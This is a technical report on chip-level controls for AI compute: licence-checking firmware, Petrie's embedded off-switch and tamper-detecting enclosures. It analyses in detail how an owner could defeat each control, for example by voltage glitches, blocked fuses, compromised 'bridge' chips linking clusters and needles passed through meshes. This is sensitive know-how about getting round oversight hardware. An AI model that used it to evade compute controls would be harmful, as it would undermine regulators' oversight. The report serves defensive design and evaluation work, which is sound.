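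Burning a fuse can also require a separate high-voltage supply, which an owner might interrupt, so the chip has to check that the fuse has changed before it grants an allowance. That check can fail, as Cullen showed when he made the RP2350 misread its one-time-programmable memory.

In Petrie's firmware scheme, the chip permanently records a licence as used when it accepts the licence, but keeps the remaining allowance only in working memory. A power cut erases the allowance, so the owner has no reason to cause one. However, an honest owner would also lose the allowance in an accidental power cut. If the power failed two days into the example licence, the owner would lose more than nine days of use.

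| Method | Effect of a power cut | Cost to an honest owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly save | Chip forgets up to an hour of work | None | Owner can repeat the power cut indefinitely |
| Hourly save, with an hour added at each start | Chip charges at least as much as it forgot | Up to 0.6% with one restart a week | Flash must be closed to the owner |
| Emergency save | Chip keeps the exact count | An extra component | Owner may disable the capacitor |
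| One-way fuses | Completed increments survive | Coarse counting, because fuses are scarce | Owner may prevent a fuse from burning |
| Unused allowance discarded | Chip loses the rest of its licence | Up to a whole licence | Long licences make restarts expensive |

### What each part of a licence stops

A licence in Petrie's firmware scheme has a signature, a chip's identity number and a sequence number, and each stops a different attack. The chip also checks that the allowance is reasonable, for instance that it isn't negative.

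| Part | Attack it stops | How a physical attack could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Writing a false licence, or raising the allowance in a real one | Skip the signature check or replace the stored public key |
| Device identity | Using one licence on many chips | Change the chip's identity number |
| Sequence number | Using one licence many times | Restore an old record of used licences |

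The sequence number works only if the chip remembers the highest one it has used. If that is 41, the chip accepts licence 42 or any later one and rejects the rest. It must record licence 42 as used before it adds the allowance. If it added the allowance first, an owner who stopped it from recording the licence could run the chip on licence 42, restart it and use the same licence again.

None of the three parts prevents stockpiling. An owner can save up valid licences and keep using the chips for months after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, the regulator demand an attestation that the earlier ones are used up. But a chip needs a secret device key to sign an attestation, and the scheme otherwise needs no secrets.

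A chip with no secure memory for old sequence numbers can generate a random number at each start and accept only a licence signed for that number, so old licences no longer work. But the chip then needs a reply from the regulator after every restart, and an old licence will work again if the owner can make the chip produce the same number twice.

The scheme also depends on two private keys kept outside the chip. Someone who stole the regulator's key could write licences for every chip, so Petrie would require signatures from several regulators, perhaps two out of three. Theft of the manufacturer's firmware-signing key would be just as dangerous, because the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and anyone who can sign firmware can replace that public key or leave out the licence check.

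An owner could also try to install genuine firmware from before the licensing update. Chips prevent this with rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only rise. According to Nvidia's product description, the H100 has it. Petrie infers that the chip has the essential features for his scheme, though he doesn't know how much secure memory it has left for licence records. In 2024 he estimated that a firmware version of the scheme could be ready within a year. He conceded that it would be vulnerable to physical attacks, but hoped these would be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The $42 attack on AMD's security processor is a reason to doubt that they would be expensive.

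### Slowing an unlicensed chip

Petrie's firmware scheme builds on work by Aarne and colleagues and on a 2024 proposal by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The RAND proposal does not specify what the meter should count, but its options include running time, energy, arithmetic operations and memory traffic.

Ansari reports that an unlicensed GPU under the RAND proposal would fall to 1% of its computing performance. At that speed, 10,000 unlicensed chips would do about as much work as 100 licensed ones. This would severely handicap anyone training a frontier model, but each chip could still run diagnostics and request a new licence. An honest owner whose licence failed to arrive could also recover more easily than if the chip refused to start.

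A throttle can slow the whole chip or only one function. Restricting memory transfers, for example, would leave the arithmetic units intact but short of data. Either way, the throttle must not depend on a single bit that a laser could flip. Petrie recommends tying the usage check to operations that the chip has to perform often and that are hard to disable.

### An off-switch in thousands of places

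Petrie's later design, the embedded off-switch, applies that idea across the whole chip using thousands of security blocks. Each block has its own allowance and performs a simple task that the chip can't work without, which Petrie calls essential logic. A block might add numbers, or route data by reading the first bit of an address and sending the data left for 0 and right for 1. A block without an allowance stops doing its task, and the computation goes wrong.

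Every block's allowance is zero when the chip starts. An ordinary processor on the chip collects a 128-bit random number from each block and sends the numbers to the authority. Once a block has verified the licence for its number, it adds the permitted amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation. Nothing outside the block has to be trustworthy, because altering a licence on the way would only make it invalid.

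This removes the need to save the count during a power failure, since the allowance always disappears. It also removes the need to keep a record of old licences, provided the random numbers never repeat by accident. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day for five years, they would use about 3.65 × 10^13 licences, and the chance that a new 128-bit number matched any earlier one would be about one in 10^25. A deliberate fault in the random number generator is a more realistic concern, and Petrie would combine several sources of randomness in each block to make such a fault harder to cause.

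As a further precaution, some blocks could use a counter made of fuses instead of random numbers. Petrie estimates that daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 fuses per block. He acknowledges that the power supply used to burn them might be vulnerable. If a fuse failed to burn, the counter would not advance, and the last licence would work again.

The design moves a lot of work to the authority, which would have to issue more than 230,000 signatures a second for a million such chips. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, but 10,000 numbers of 16 bytes come to 160 kilobytes. Owners of isolated data centres might worry that a hidden program could smuggle out data through this channel.

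### Glitching 10,000 blocks

A single licence check gives the attacker an advantage, because defeating it once is enough. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because the attacker has to get past thousands of physically separate circuits without damaging any of the essential logic. To protect further against glitching, he suggests that the blocks could make their checks at random times, so that one glitch couldn't hit all of them at the critical moment, and that each block could have a glitch detector that resets its allowance.

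Having many blocks gives more protection if one glitch can't reach them all. Suppose a glitch has a 0.1% chance of making a given block accept a false licence. An attacker who had to glitch the blocks one at a time would need about 1,000 attempts for each, or 10 million for all 10,000 blocks. At the AMD attack's rate of 1,100 attempts an hour, that would take more than a year.

But blocks that share a power supply all feel the same voltage glitch, and a block that has accepted a false licence stays open while the attacker tries again. Each glitch would open about 0.1% of the blocks that were still closed. The expected number of closed blocks after n glitches is

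10,000 × 0.999ⁿ,

which falls below one after about 9,200 glitches. The attack would take eight or nine hours. Random timing doesn't change this result by itself. It lowers the chance that a glitch hits a given block at the right moment, but the attacker can still keep the successes and repeat the failures.

The detectors are therefore more important than the number of blocks. Even if each detector catches only 1% of the glitches that reach it, an open block is ten times as likely to lose its allowance at the next glitch as a closed block is to open. The share of open blocks would level off at about 9%, and the chip would remain useless. But if the attacker finds a kind of glitch that all the detectors miss, the attack again takes less than a working day.

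Limiting the allowance the circuit can hold would also help. Without a limit, a false licence could grant any amount, so one successful attack might last until the next power cut. A limit of one day's allowance would force the owner to repeat the attack for every day of work.

Attackers could also target the reset signal that sets every allowance to zero at the start, as hackers did with the Xbox 360's reset signal. If a disturbance stopped the signal from reaching the registers, they could start with arbitrary values, almost all of which would be positive allowances. A block could guard against this by requiring proof that it had verified a licence since the last start.

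### Do the blocks fit?

Petrie bases the size of a block on a published ECDSA circuit with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000, which he rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks in an H100, the calculation is

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005,

or 0.5% of the chip's transistors. The arithmetic is correct, but the share of the chip's area could be different, because some circuits pack their transistors more densely than others and the blocks also need wiring. Petrie accepts that spreading thousands of blocks across a chip could complicate its layout.

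Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors "appears tight" once designers add constant-time cryptography, masking and glitch detectors. He bases this on experience with smart cards and payment terminals, where side-channel protection uses area, power and design effort. He doesn't estimate how large a protected block would be.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to Petrie's main design, because constant-time code and masking protect secrets, and a block that only verifies signatures has none. They would matter for the alternative blocks, which share a secret AES key with the authority. The objection is stronger for glitch protection, which every block needs. Petrie says 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, which allows about 80,000 transistors per block. The claim therefore holds if protection less than doubles the size of a block. If protection made each block ten times larger,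 10,000 blocks would need 5% of the chip's transistors, which a manufacturer would notice.

Designers could also use fewer, larger blocks. A thousand blocks of 400,000 transistors each would take up the same 0.5%. This would weaken security only a little against a glitch that reaches every block at once, because the attacker in the earlier example would still need about 6,900 glitches instead of 9,200. But an owner who used a laser, or edited the circuits one by one, would have only a tenth as many blocks to defeat. Ansari sees the lack of a single protected boundary as the design's main weakness, since every block is exposed on the chip. The alternative is to put the checks in one processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure.

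### What a prototype would have to measure

Petrie's paper describes a design but reports no measurements, so much of the dispute can't be settled without testing hardware. Designers could build the first version on a reprogrammable chip, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest for testing defences when chip makers won't cooperate. They could cut its power at thousands of random moments and check whether any work went uncounted or any licence worked twice. Glitch tests would need a purpose-built chip, because a reprogrammable one has a different layout and power supply from an AI accelerator.

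Testers could most easily measure a protected block's size, its power use and any effect on the chip's speed. They would also need to count how many blocks open after a single disturbance. If one disturbance tends to open many blocks together, the calculations above are too favourable to the defender.

False alarms could be the hardest problem. If each block's detector wrongly reset its allowance only once in ten years, a chip with 10,000 blocks would still have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or almost three a day. Each would stop part of the chip until a new licence arrived. Reducing this to one false alarm a year per chip would require each detector to average only one in 10,000 years. The tests would have to run real training jobs, since sudden changes in power use are the most likely cause of false alarms.

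A prototype would also have to show how much work a chip can do with some of its blocks closed. The H100 has 132 processor clusters, so 10,000 blocks would mean about 76 in each. If every block affected only its own cluster, an attacker who opened 99% of the blocks at random would open all 76 in just under half of the clusters, and could run programs on those alone. If some blocks also controlled paths that all the clusters share, the same attacker might be unable to run any programs.

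## Why enforcing a policy differs from securing a cryptographic function

A prototype off-switch would have no agreed test to pass, whereas published standards define the correct output of a cipher or signature circuit and laboratories know how to check it. A chip that enforces a limit on AI training would use these circuits, but it would also have to do several things that no cipher does.

### A fixed target

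AES is a primitive, a small cryptographic function from which designers build larger systems. It takes a key and a 16-byte block of data and returns another 16-byte block. The US government adopted it in 2001, and its mapping from inputs to outputs has not changed since. The standard includes worked examples, which a correct circuit must reproduce exactly. Compact AES circuits need only a few thousand logic gates.

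Cryptographers also agree on what AES should achieve. An attacker who can have any data encrypted, but doesn't know the key, should be unable to tell the results from those of a random rearrangement of all possible blocks. Similarly, a signature scheme should prevent an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages they choose from producing a valid signature on a new one.

These goals don't make the hardware safe, because they assume that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Attackers have extracted AES and ECDSA keys from physical signals. But the designer of an AES circuit knows exactly what it should do, and an evaluator can tell when it has failed.

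### What the standard tests examine

The main US standard for products that perform cryptography is FIPS 140-3, issued in 2019. Accredited laboratories test a "cryptographic module", which may be a chip, a circuit board or a program. They check that it uses approved algorithms, produces the correct outputs for test inputs, tests itself, restricts who can use its functions, and generates, stores and erases keys properly.

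The standard has four levels. For hardware, Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering. Level 3 adds a response, such as erasing secrets when someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires protection on every side and against abnormal voltages and temperatures. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted only four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating.

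Evaluators look for side-channel leaks with a different kind of test. In the most common one, test vector leakage assessment, they record the chip's power use many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs. If the power use is unrelated to the data, the two groups should have the same average at every moment. The evaluators compare them by calculating

t = (difference between the averages) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

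where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recordings. They usually report a leak if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5.

If the true difference is 0.01 and both standard deviations are 1, t would be about 2.2 with 100,000 recordings in each group, and the chip would pass. With 500,000, t would be about 5 and it would fail. So a pass means only that the evaluators found no leak with the recordings they took, and a failure doesn't prove that anyone could recover the key.

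O'Gara and colleagues want AI hardware to undergo regular audits against standards modelled on FIPS, with extra requirements for side channels and high-performance chips. This would help protect the device key. But a FIPS certificate covers only what is inside a boundary the manufacturer draws. If the boundary encloses the module that signs usage reports, the certificate is evidence that the module protects its key and signs correctly. It doesn't cover whether the reported number is right, whether the chip stays within its limit, or what the chip next to it is doing.

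A standard for usage meters could borrow the known-answer test. The laboratory would run a program that performs, say, 10^18 operations and check that the count rises by 10^18. This would catch a badly designed meter, but it might not show whether the meter stays accurate when the owner of a governed chip chooses the programs and disturbs the chip while they run.

### One limit, six differences

Suppose a regulator forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without permission, and wants the chips to enforce the limit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying workloads, making hardware resist tampering, and enforcing limits on computation as three separate open problems. Enforcing this limit requires progress on all three.

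Enforcing a compute policy differs from running AES in at least six ways. O'Gara et al. and Petrie and Aarne discuss most of the difficulties below, but the contrast with cryptographic primitives is this report's inference from their work.

### The count comes from outside the protected circuit

AES encrypts data correctly even if someone gives it the wrong data, but a training limit fails when its input is wrong. The security module must determine how many operations the chip performed from signals that originate outside the module, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a trustworthy module cannot make up for corrupted input.

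Petrie and Aarne list five possible sources of information: the accelerator's memory, the instructions sent to it, its network traffic, its performance counters and its power use. Each gives an attacker another wire, sensor or piece of firmware to interfere with. For example, a separate device plugged into the server could read the accelerator's memory, but the data would pass through several other components, where a sophisticated owner might falsify it.

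Power use is harder to falsify with software, but an owner can modify the circuit board. If the chip estimated its operations from a power sensor that read 20% too low, it would perform 1.25 × 10^26 operations before its count reached 10^26, and its signature on the false count would still be valid.

The regulator also has to know what the operations were for. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre's work is inference (running finished models) when the whole site is training one model. If the training run used 10^26 operations, the developer would report only 2 × 10^25.

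One way to check such claims is to identify the workload from its physical signals. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) studies this with measurements from an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. The accompanying power recordings cover seventeen open models and twenty-five non-AI workloads, and include 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings, each five seconds long. Tests of AES include nothing like the adversarial recordings, because AES has the same correct output whatever the user intends. A workload classifier has to be tested against people who change their programs to mislead it, and they can keep finding new ways to do so after the test.

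### The history has to survive

The output of AES depends only on the key and the input block, but checking a training limit requires knowing how much compute has gone into a model over months or years. A chip that stores this total has to keep it from being lost in a power cut or altered in memory.

Petrie and Aarne propose keeping the history with the data instead. In their design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component called an Interlock. Before a training run, every accelerator restarts to clear its memory and begins a new session with its count at zero. The chips then attach a record of past operations to the data they exchange.

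This moves the problem to the restart. Memory chips can hold their contents for a short time without power, and longer when cold. Petrie and Aarne note that the power has to stay off long enough for the data to disappear. If an owner could preserve a half-trained model through the restart, training could resume with the count at zero.

An owner could also save the model elsewhere, disguise it as ordinary training data, and load it into a "new" run. To prevent this, which they call laundering, Petrie and Aarne would either require an auditor to vouch for incoming data or delay it, perhaps by three months. With that delay, an owner who wanted to reach 10^27 operations in runs of 10^26 would need ten runs and nine delays, which would take at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays, for a total of 30 months.) Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, but the chip would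 have to track their total so that an owner couldn't load a whole model in pieces.

Enforcing a three-month wait requires a reliable date, but an owner can disconnect a clock's battery or disturb its timing. Petrie and Aarne suggest using outside evidence, such as a fingerprint of the data that has been in a public blockchain for long enough. The chip then doesn't need its own clock to establish the data's age, but it still has to check the evidence, and a fault could make it skip that check.

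### The rules change

A limit of 10^26 operations will have a different effect in five years. Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. Developers also keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation. They can train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. Ansari concludes that mechanisms tied to training computation will need continuous adjustment. The chips must therefore accept new rules after they are sold, but reject rules written by their owners.

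Petrie and Aarne would require k out of n parties to sign each update, so that no single government or company could impose one. The chip would check the signatures, count the valid ones and compare the total with k. This protects well against stolen signing keys, because a thief would need k of them.

Requiring multiple signatures does much less against physical faults. The published procedure ends in one comparison, and a fault that made it pass would let an unsigned update through whether k, the number of signatures required, was 1 or 10. A fault could also change the stored value of k. If k is 5, the chip stores it in binary as 101, and changing the first bit leaves 001, so one signature would be enough. Under an international agreement, the chip's owner might be one of the governments entitled to sign, and could supply that signature itself. An update can also replace the list of approved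 signers, so a single brief fault could give the owner permanent control. Petrie and Aarne do not describe these attacks, but they discuss using voltage glitches to bypass firmware signature checks, and want their processor to resist such glitches.

An owner may also prefer to keep the old rules. Petrie and Aarne would deal with this by making chips depend on regularly issued licences, each specifying the oldest version of the rules the chip may use. If a licence lasts three months, the owner can ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but make more work for honest owners.

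Those owners may also want protection from future regulators. One option is a fallback version of the rules that slows the chip but that no update can remove. But nobody could then repair a security flaw in the fallback without the owners' cooperation, and some owners would be the people exploiting it.

Cryptographic algorithms sometimes need replacing too. Quantum computers may eventually break ECDSA, and a chip with ECDSA built into its circuits could not switch to another scheme. But cryptographers change standards over decades and publish the replacement well in advance.

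### The decision has to reach the rest of the chip

A cipher is done once it produces an output. Hardware that enforces a training limit also has to stop the arithmetic units, which take up much of the chip and were designed for speed. If a fault keeps the throttle from engaging, the chip can continue training even if it produces and signs a correct count.

The owner may also be able to bypass the throttle. In what Petrie calls execution bypass, the owner rewrites a program to use only the parts of the chip that no security block controls. He recommends auditing the chip's layout to make sure several blocks guard every path. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar problem with limits on the fast links between accelerators. An owner could send the data through the server's main processor instead, though more slowly. Neither method needs a physical attack, but a fault that opened a few gates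 would make more paths available.

Controlling the flow of data takes much more hardware than signing a report. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, without dedicated circuits, encrypting an H100's traffic would take about 0.5% of its computing power for the connection to the host computer, about 3% for the links to other GPUs, and about 11% for the chip's own memory. An Interlock has to keep up with the data, whereas a signing circuit can stay small however fast the chip is, so the Interlock presents a larger target to an attacker with a probe or a laser.

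### The limit applies to many chips together

A verifier can check an AES circuit without knowing what any other circuit is doing. But the training limit of 10^26 operations only makes sense for a whole cluster, because no single accelerator can perform that many in a reasonable time.

Adding up the chips' counts can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip keeps only a running total, A receives a total of 3,000 from B, adds its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne solve this by giving every chip a log with a separate entry for each session that contributed to its data, which the chip sends with its results. The receiving chip adds any missing entries to its own log and, where both logs contain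 the same session, keeps the higher count. A log for a million sources would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that accelerators normally exchange.

This works as long as every chip passes on its log. Suppose an owner has two clusters that each perform 6 × 10^25 operations, which is within the limit of 10^26. If they train one model together, their total would reach 1.2 × 10^26, but the logs should make it possible to detect the joint run and stop it at 10^26.

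If the owner compromises one chip in each cluster, the two chips can exchange averaged gradients over a private link, and each can present what it receives as its own work, without the other cluster's log. All the other chips still work properly. Their meters are accurate, their signatures are valid and their throttles would close at the limit, but the counts in their logs never reach that limit. O'Gara and colleagues identified this kind of bridge as a threat to limits on cluster size, and the same reasoning applies to limits on a shared operation count.

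If compromising a chip cost $100,000, defeating the throttles on 100,000 chips would cost $10 billion, but compromising two chips to act as bridges would cost $200,000. A defence that makes large-scale tampering unaffordable may therefore do little to protect a limit on a cluster.

The number of bridges the owner needs depends on how often the clusters have to exchange data. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes. The network cards that Petrie and Aarne describe can carry up to 100 gigabytes a second, so one card could send the set in 20 seconds. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on computers that synchronised once every 38 minutes. At that interval, one card would be busy less than 1% of the time. However, INTELLECT-1 was far smaller than a frontier model, and Ansari cites doubts about whether training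 with so little communication can keep up with the frontier. Clusters that had to synchronise every second would need at least twenty such links in each direction.

Encryption between the chips does not remove the danger. Each chip in Petrie and Aarne's design encrypts its data with one session key and gives that key to every recipient, so that it can send the same data to many of them efficiently. An owner who extracts the key from any recipient can read what the sender transmits and send false data in the sender's name. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the sender occasionally sign a fingerprint of its past messages with its private key, which the recipients do not have. This would expose someone impersonating an honest chip, but not a compromised chip that signs with its own key.

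### Training may survive errors

If one bit of an ECDSA signature changes, verification fails. AI training tolerates errors better. It already uses rounded numbers and random samples of data, so a few wrong multiplications may only slow it down slightly.

AI training can tolerate some arithmetic errors, which gives a chip's owner more room to attack. Disturbing a chip so that its meter misses operations may also cause errors in the arithmetic. Those errors would ruin the output of a cryptographic circuit, but a developer might accept them if the model still learned. The same tolerance could weaken an off-switch that works by making calculations go wrong, because the errors have to be bad enough to spoil the training.

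Cheating is also harder to prove. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a trusted processor could recalculate a random sample of the accelerator's results to confirm that the accelerator did the work it reported. But two correct calculations can differ in their last digits if they add the same numbers in a different order, so the check would have to tolerate small differences. Large clusters also produce occasional hardware errors. A single mismatch would therefore be weak evidence against the owner, whereas a single invalid signature is enough to reject a message.

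This is the least certain of the six differences. The bit flips in the GPUHammer experiment made models less accurate, and one flip in the wrong place can turn a small number into a huge one. Measurements would be needed to show how much disturbance a frontier training run could tolerate.

### Can a licence, a counter and a gate do the job?

A design like Petrie's off-switch could address these problems by leaving the complicated decisions to the authority. The chip would only check a signed licence, count down an allowance, and close a gate when the allowance reaches zero. Checking a signature is a standard cryptographic function, and the counter and gate are simpler still. If the whole policy can be reduced to a few small circuits with exact rules, engineers should be able to secure it as they would a cipher.

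The reply handles changing rules well. The chip always deducts one unit from its licence for each operation and never works without a licence. If the regulator lowers the limit, the authority signs fewer or smaller licences. The chip also needs to store little history, because the authority can record how much it has licensed. The path from the measurement to the gate becomes very short, because each block counts its own operations.

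But the blocks can't detect what the operations are for. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 10^26 in about 29 days. If the authority licenses them for a month to answer customers' questions, it has also licensed enough computation to train a model up to the limit. To enforce a rule about training, the authority has to find out how the owner uses the chips. Petrie treats how the authority decides as out of scope.

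The authority could avoid the question by limiting all computation, whatever its purpose. An owner would then gain nothing by linking two clusters, because both would draw on the same budget. This may be enough if the authority only wants to stop stolen or smuggled chips from working. But it is a crude limit on training, because a company with millions of users could exhaust its budget without training anything, and two companies that were each within budget could still train a model together.

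Petrie does not make the comparison below, which applies his design to each of the six differences.

| Difference from a cipher | What the three circuits solve | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Outside measurement | Each block counts its own operations | Whether the operations belong to training |
| Long history | The authority keeps the long-term total | Matching licences to owners and models |
| Changing rules | The authority changes the licences, not the chip | Nobody can repair a flawed block after manufacture |
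| Control of the chip | The gate is part of logic the chip needs | Faults in the gate, and paths without one |
| Many chips | One budget can cover all of an owner's chips | Separate owners can pool their work |
| Tolerance of errors | Little | Training may continue with some blocks closed |

The reduction therefore works for a simple policy that lets a chip do a certain amount of work before it has to stop. To enforce a limit on training this way, someone outside the chip still has to translate that limit into an amount of work the chip may do, using reports or inspections that an owner can try to falsify.

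Five months earlier, James Petrie had proposed nearly the opposite approach in a paper with Aarne. They would give each accelerator a "guarantee processor" that could examine the workload to determine what it was doing. Ideally, it would be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processor clusters on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The complete system has 25 design requirements, including accurate timekeeping, secure updates and access to workload data. Such a processor could directly apply a rule about training, but it would have far more software and connections to attack than a block of 40,000 transistors. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much routing all data through the processor would slow the chip.

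A designer can thus choose a small circuit that has no access to the chip's workload, or a larger one that has access but is harder to protect. Combining the two could still be insecure. O'Gara and colleagues point out that secure components can form an insecure system if an attacker can alter the data passing between them.

### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification means proving that a design meets its specification in every case, rather than testing a selection of cases. The licence, counter and gate make a good example. Let L be the total of all the licences a block has accepted, U the number of operations it has performed, and A its remaining allowance. The block should always satisfy

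A + U = L.

All three start at zero. A licence for x operations adds x to both A and L, and performing an operation takes 1 from A and adds 1 to U, so A + U always equals L. The gate allows an operation only when A is at least 1, so A can't fall below zero and U can't exceed L. The block therefore can't perform more operations than its licences permit, whatever order the licences and operations come in.

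This result is valuable because no amount of testing could cover every possible order. O'Gara and colleagues recommend formal verification for the most important components and think it is most practical for small cryptographic modules. They doubt that anyone could verify every component under all relevant conditions. According to Petrie and Aarne, the security logic on the small control processors in Nvidia's GPUs already appears to be formally verified.

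The proof assumes that A changes only when the block accepts a licence or performs an operation, but a laser can change A directly. If A is zero and the laser sets the bit that represents 1,024, the block can perform 1,024 operations without a licence. The algebra is still correct, but its assumption no longer holds. Cryptographic proofs also assume that the hardware computes correctly, which is why one faulty RSA signature can reveal a key that nobody could calculate from the correct ones.

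Designers can include faults in the proof, but only those they have thought of and can describe precisely. For example, the block could store two copies of A and open the gate only if they match. Designers could then prove that no single flipped bit in either copy will open the gate without a licence. That proof would not cover an attacker who flips the same bit in both copies, or who changes the signal that opens the gate.

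The specification may also differ from the policy. In the equation, U is the number of operations one block performs. The proof doesn't connect U to a training run, or to the work of a second cluster on the other side of a compromised chip. Even if the regulator had a correct proof for every block, someone could still exceed its limit.

Some attacks also exploit interactions between parts that designers analyse separately. O'Gara and colleagues cite Spectre and Meltdown, which exploited the way processors work ahead on instructions they may later discard. The discarded work was supposed to be invisible to programs, but it left traces that they could measure. To rule out such attacks, designers would have to analyse the system's layers together, which makes the proof much larger.

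Extending formal verification to AI security is still a research goal. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked this goal ninth in importance among the field's priorities. They were mainly thinking of preventing dangerous actions by AI systems, such as removing data without permission. They ranked a tamper-proof module for protecting a model's weights eighth, but such a module would not by itself count training operations.

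A proof also applies to the chip's design, not to the manufactured chip that the owner has. Petrie would take apart and image a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. If 1% of chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But an attacker who only wants to link clusters needs very few altered chips. If 10 in 100,000 had been altered, the chance would fall to about 3%.

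## Enclosures and other defences against tampering

Inspecting a sample of finished chips cannot catch an owner who alters a chip after buying it. Altering a chip usually requires access to the circuit board or the silicon. The voltage glitches on AMD's server processors required connections to the board, the memory-bus attacks required an interposer in a socket, and the laser attacks required exposed silicon. A sealed enclosure would make all of these parts harder to reach. It would protect much less against attacks through the power cable, which don't require opening the case.

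### Four terms and two tests

O'Gara and colleagues define four terms for protection against tampering. Tamper-proof protection makes tampering impossible for any relevant attacker, given their capabilities and budget. Tamper-resistant protection raises the cost beyond what some, but not all, of those attackers can afford. Tamper-evident protection lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, but doesn't prevent it. Tamper-responding protection reacts when it detects an attack, for example by erasing keys.

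Engineers can add resin coatings, seals and alarms to a device, but whether it is tamper-proof depends on the attackers it faces. A device that resists current attackers can become vulnerable when tools get cheaper or a better-funded attacker targets it.

A protection can also work against one attack and fail completely against another. For example, one owner might unplug a chip and cut it open, while another might keep it running in its closed case and disturb or measure its power supply.

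| Protection | Chip opened without power | Chip attacked through its power supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant: hard resin around the chip | Takes longer and may ruin the chip, but the owner can practise on others | Resin makes no difference; filtering the supply would help |
| Tamper-evident: a seal on the case | Seal breaks, which matters if an inspector comes | Seal stays intact |
| Tamper-responding: an alarm that erases keys when the case opens | No response unless the alarm has a battery | No response unless the alarm also monitors the voltage |
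| Tamper-proof | Must defeat every relevant attacker | Must defeat every relevant attacker |

### Conductive meshes

The usual alarm for a small, valuable device is a conductive mesh, a thin metal track that winds back and forth through the wall of the enclosure. A circuit inside measures the track's resistance or its capacitance (the charge it holds at a given voltage), which changes if the track is cut or moved. If the track is 0.1 millimetres wide with 0.1-millimetre gaps, a drill 0.3 millimetres wide will always cut right through it, but a needle thinner than 0.1 millimetres could pass through a gap.

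The monitoring circuit has to keep measuring when the device is off. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019) describes the usual solution, which is to give the circuit its own battery.

Companies already use such enclosures for hardware security modules, which are small computers that store keys for banks and cloud services. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) compares two of these modules. Amazon's module, certified at Level 3 of the FIPS standard, has a metal case with a removable cover and a switch that makes the module erase its secrets. IBM's 4767, certified at Level 4, has a mesh around the electronics, along with voltage and temperature sensors.

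Petrie and Aarne write that nobody has publicly broken the Level 4 devices now on sale, although someone did break an older IBM model. Manufacturers publish little about their designs, so the lack of published attacks is only weak evidence of security. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Staat and colleagues cite successful attacks on simpler products. Some researchers used needles to get past the tamper protection of two payment terminals, and others avoided a chip's detectors by probing it from the back.

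### Listening for intruders with radio

Radio can monitor a whole server for tampering without a mesh around it. One antenna inside the metal case transmits, another receives, and the signal reflects off everything in between. A metal needle pushed through the lid changes these reflections. The system records a reference measurement while the machine is known to be intact, then keeps measuring and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

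Staat and colleagues tested this with a robot that lowered needles through holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick once they were 16 millimetres deep. The researchers then monitored a running Dell server for ten days while its workload varied. They detected 1-millimetre-thick needles, inserted to a depth of 40 millimetres, at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with a laboratory instrument and at 90 to 108 with cheap radio chips.

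These figures overstate the coverage. A needle would fit at 170 positions, but the researchers tested only the region their antennas covered well. The experiment had no false alarms, but only because they set the threshold high enough that no normal measurement would cross it. They didn't test plastic needles, which would disturb the signal less than metal ones, or the effects of heat, cold and vibration during shipping.

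Cooling fans make the problem harder because they move constantly. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) measured their effect in a desktop computer. The team also installed a panel of 64 small, individually switchable reflectors to change how radio waves travelled inside the case. The needles were 0.3 millimetres thick and went 20 millimetres deep, and the system used a much narrower range of frequencies than the 2021 version.

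| Reflector panel | Fan when threshold was set | Fan during test | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | Off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random settings | Off | On | 83% | 7% |
| Random settings | On | On | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | Off | On | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | On | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, the designer had to choose between constant false alarms and missing three out of four needles. Tuning the panel largely resolved this trade-off, but a false-alarm rate of 2.4% per measurement is still far too high for continuous monitoring. At one measurement a minute, the system would average about 35 false alarms a day.

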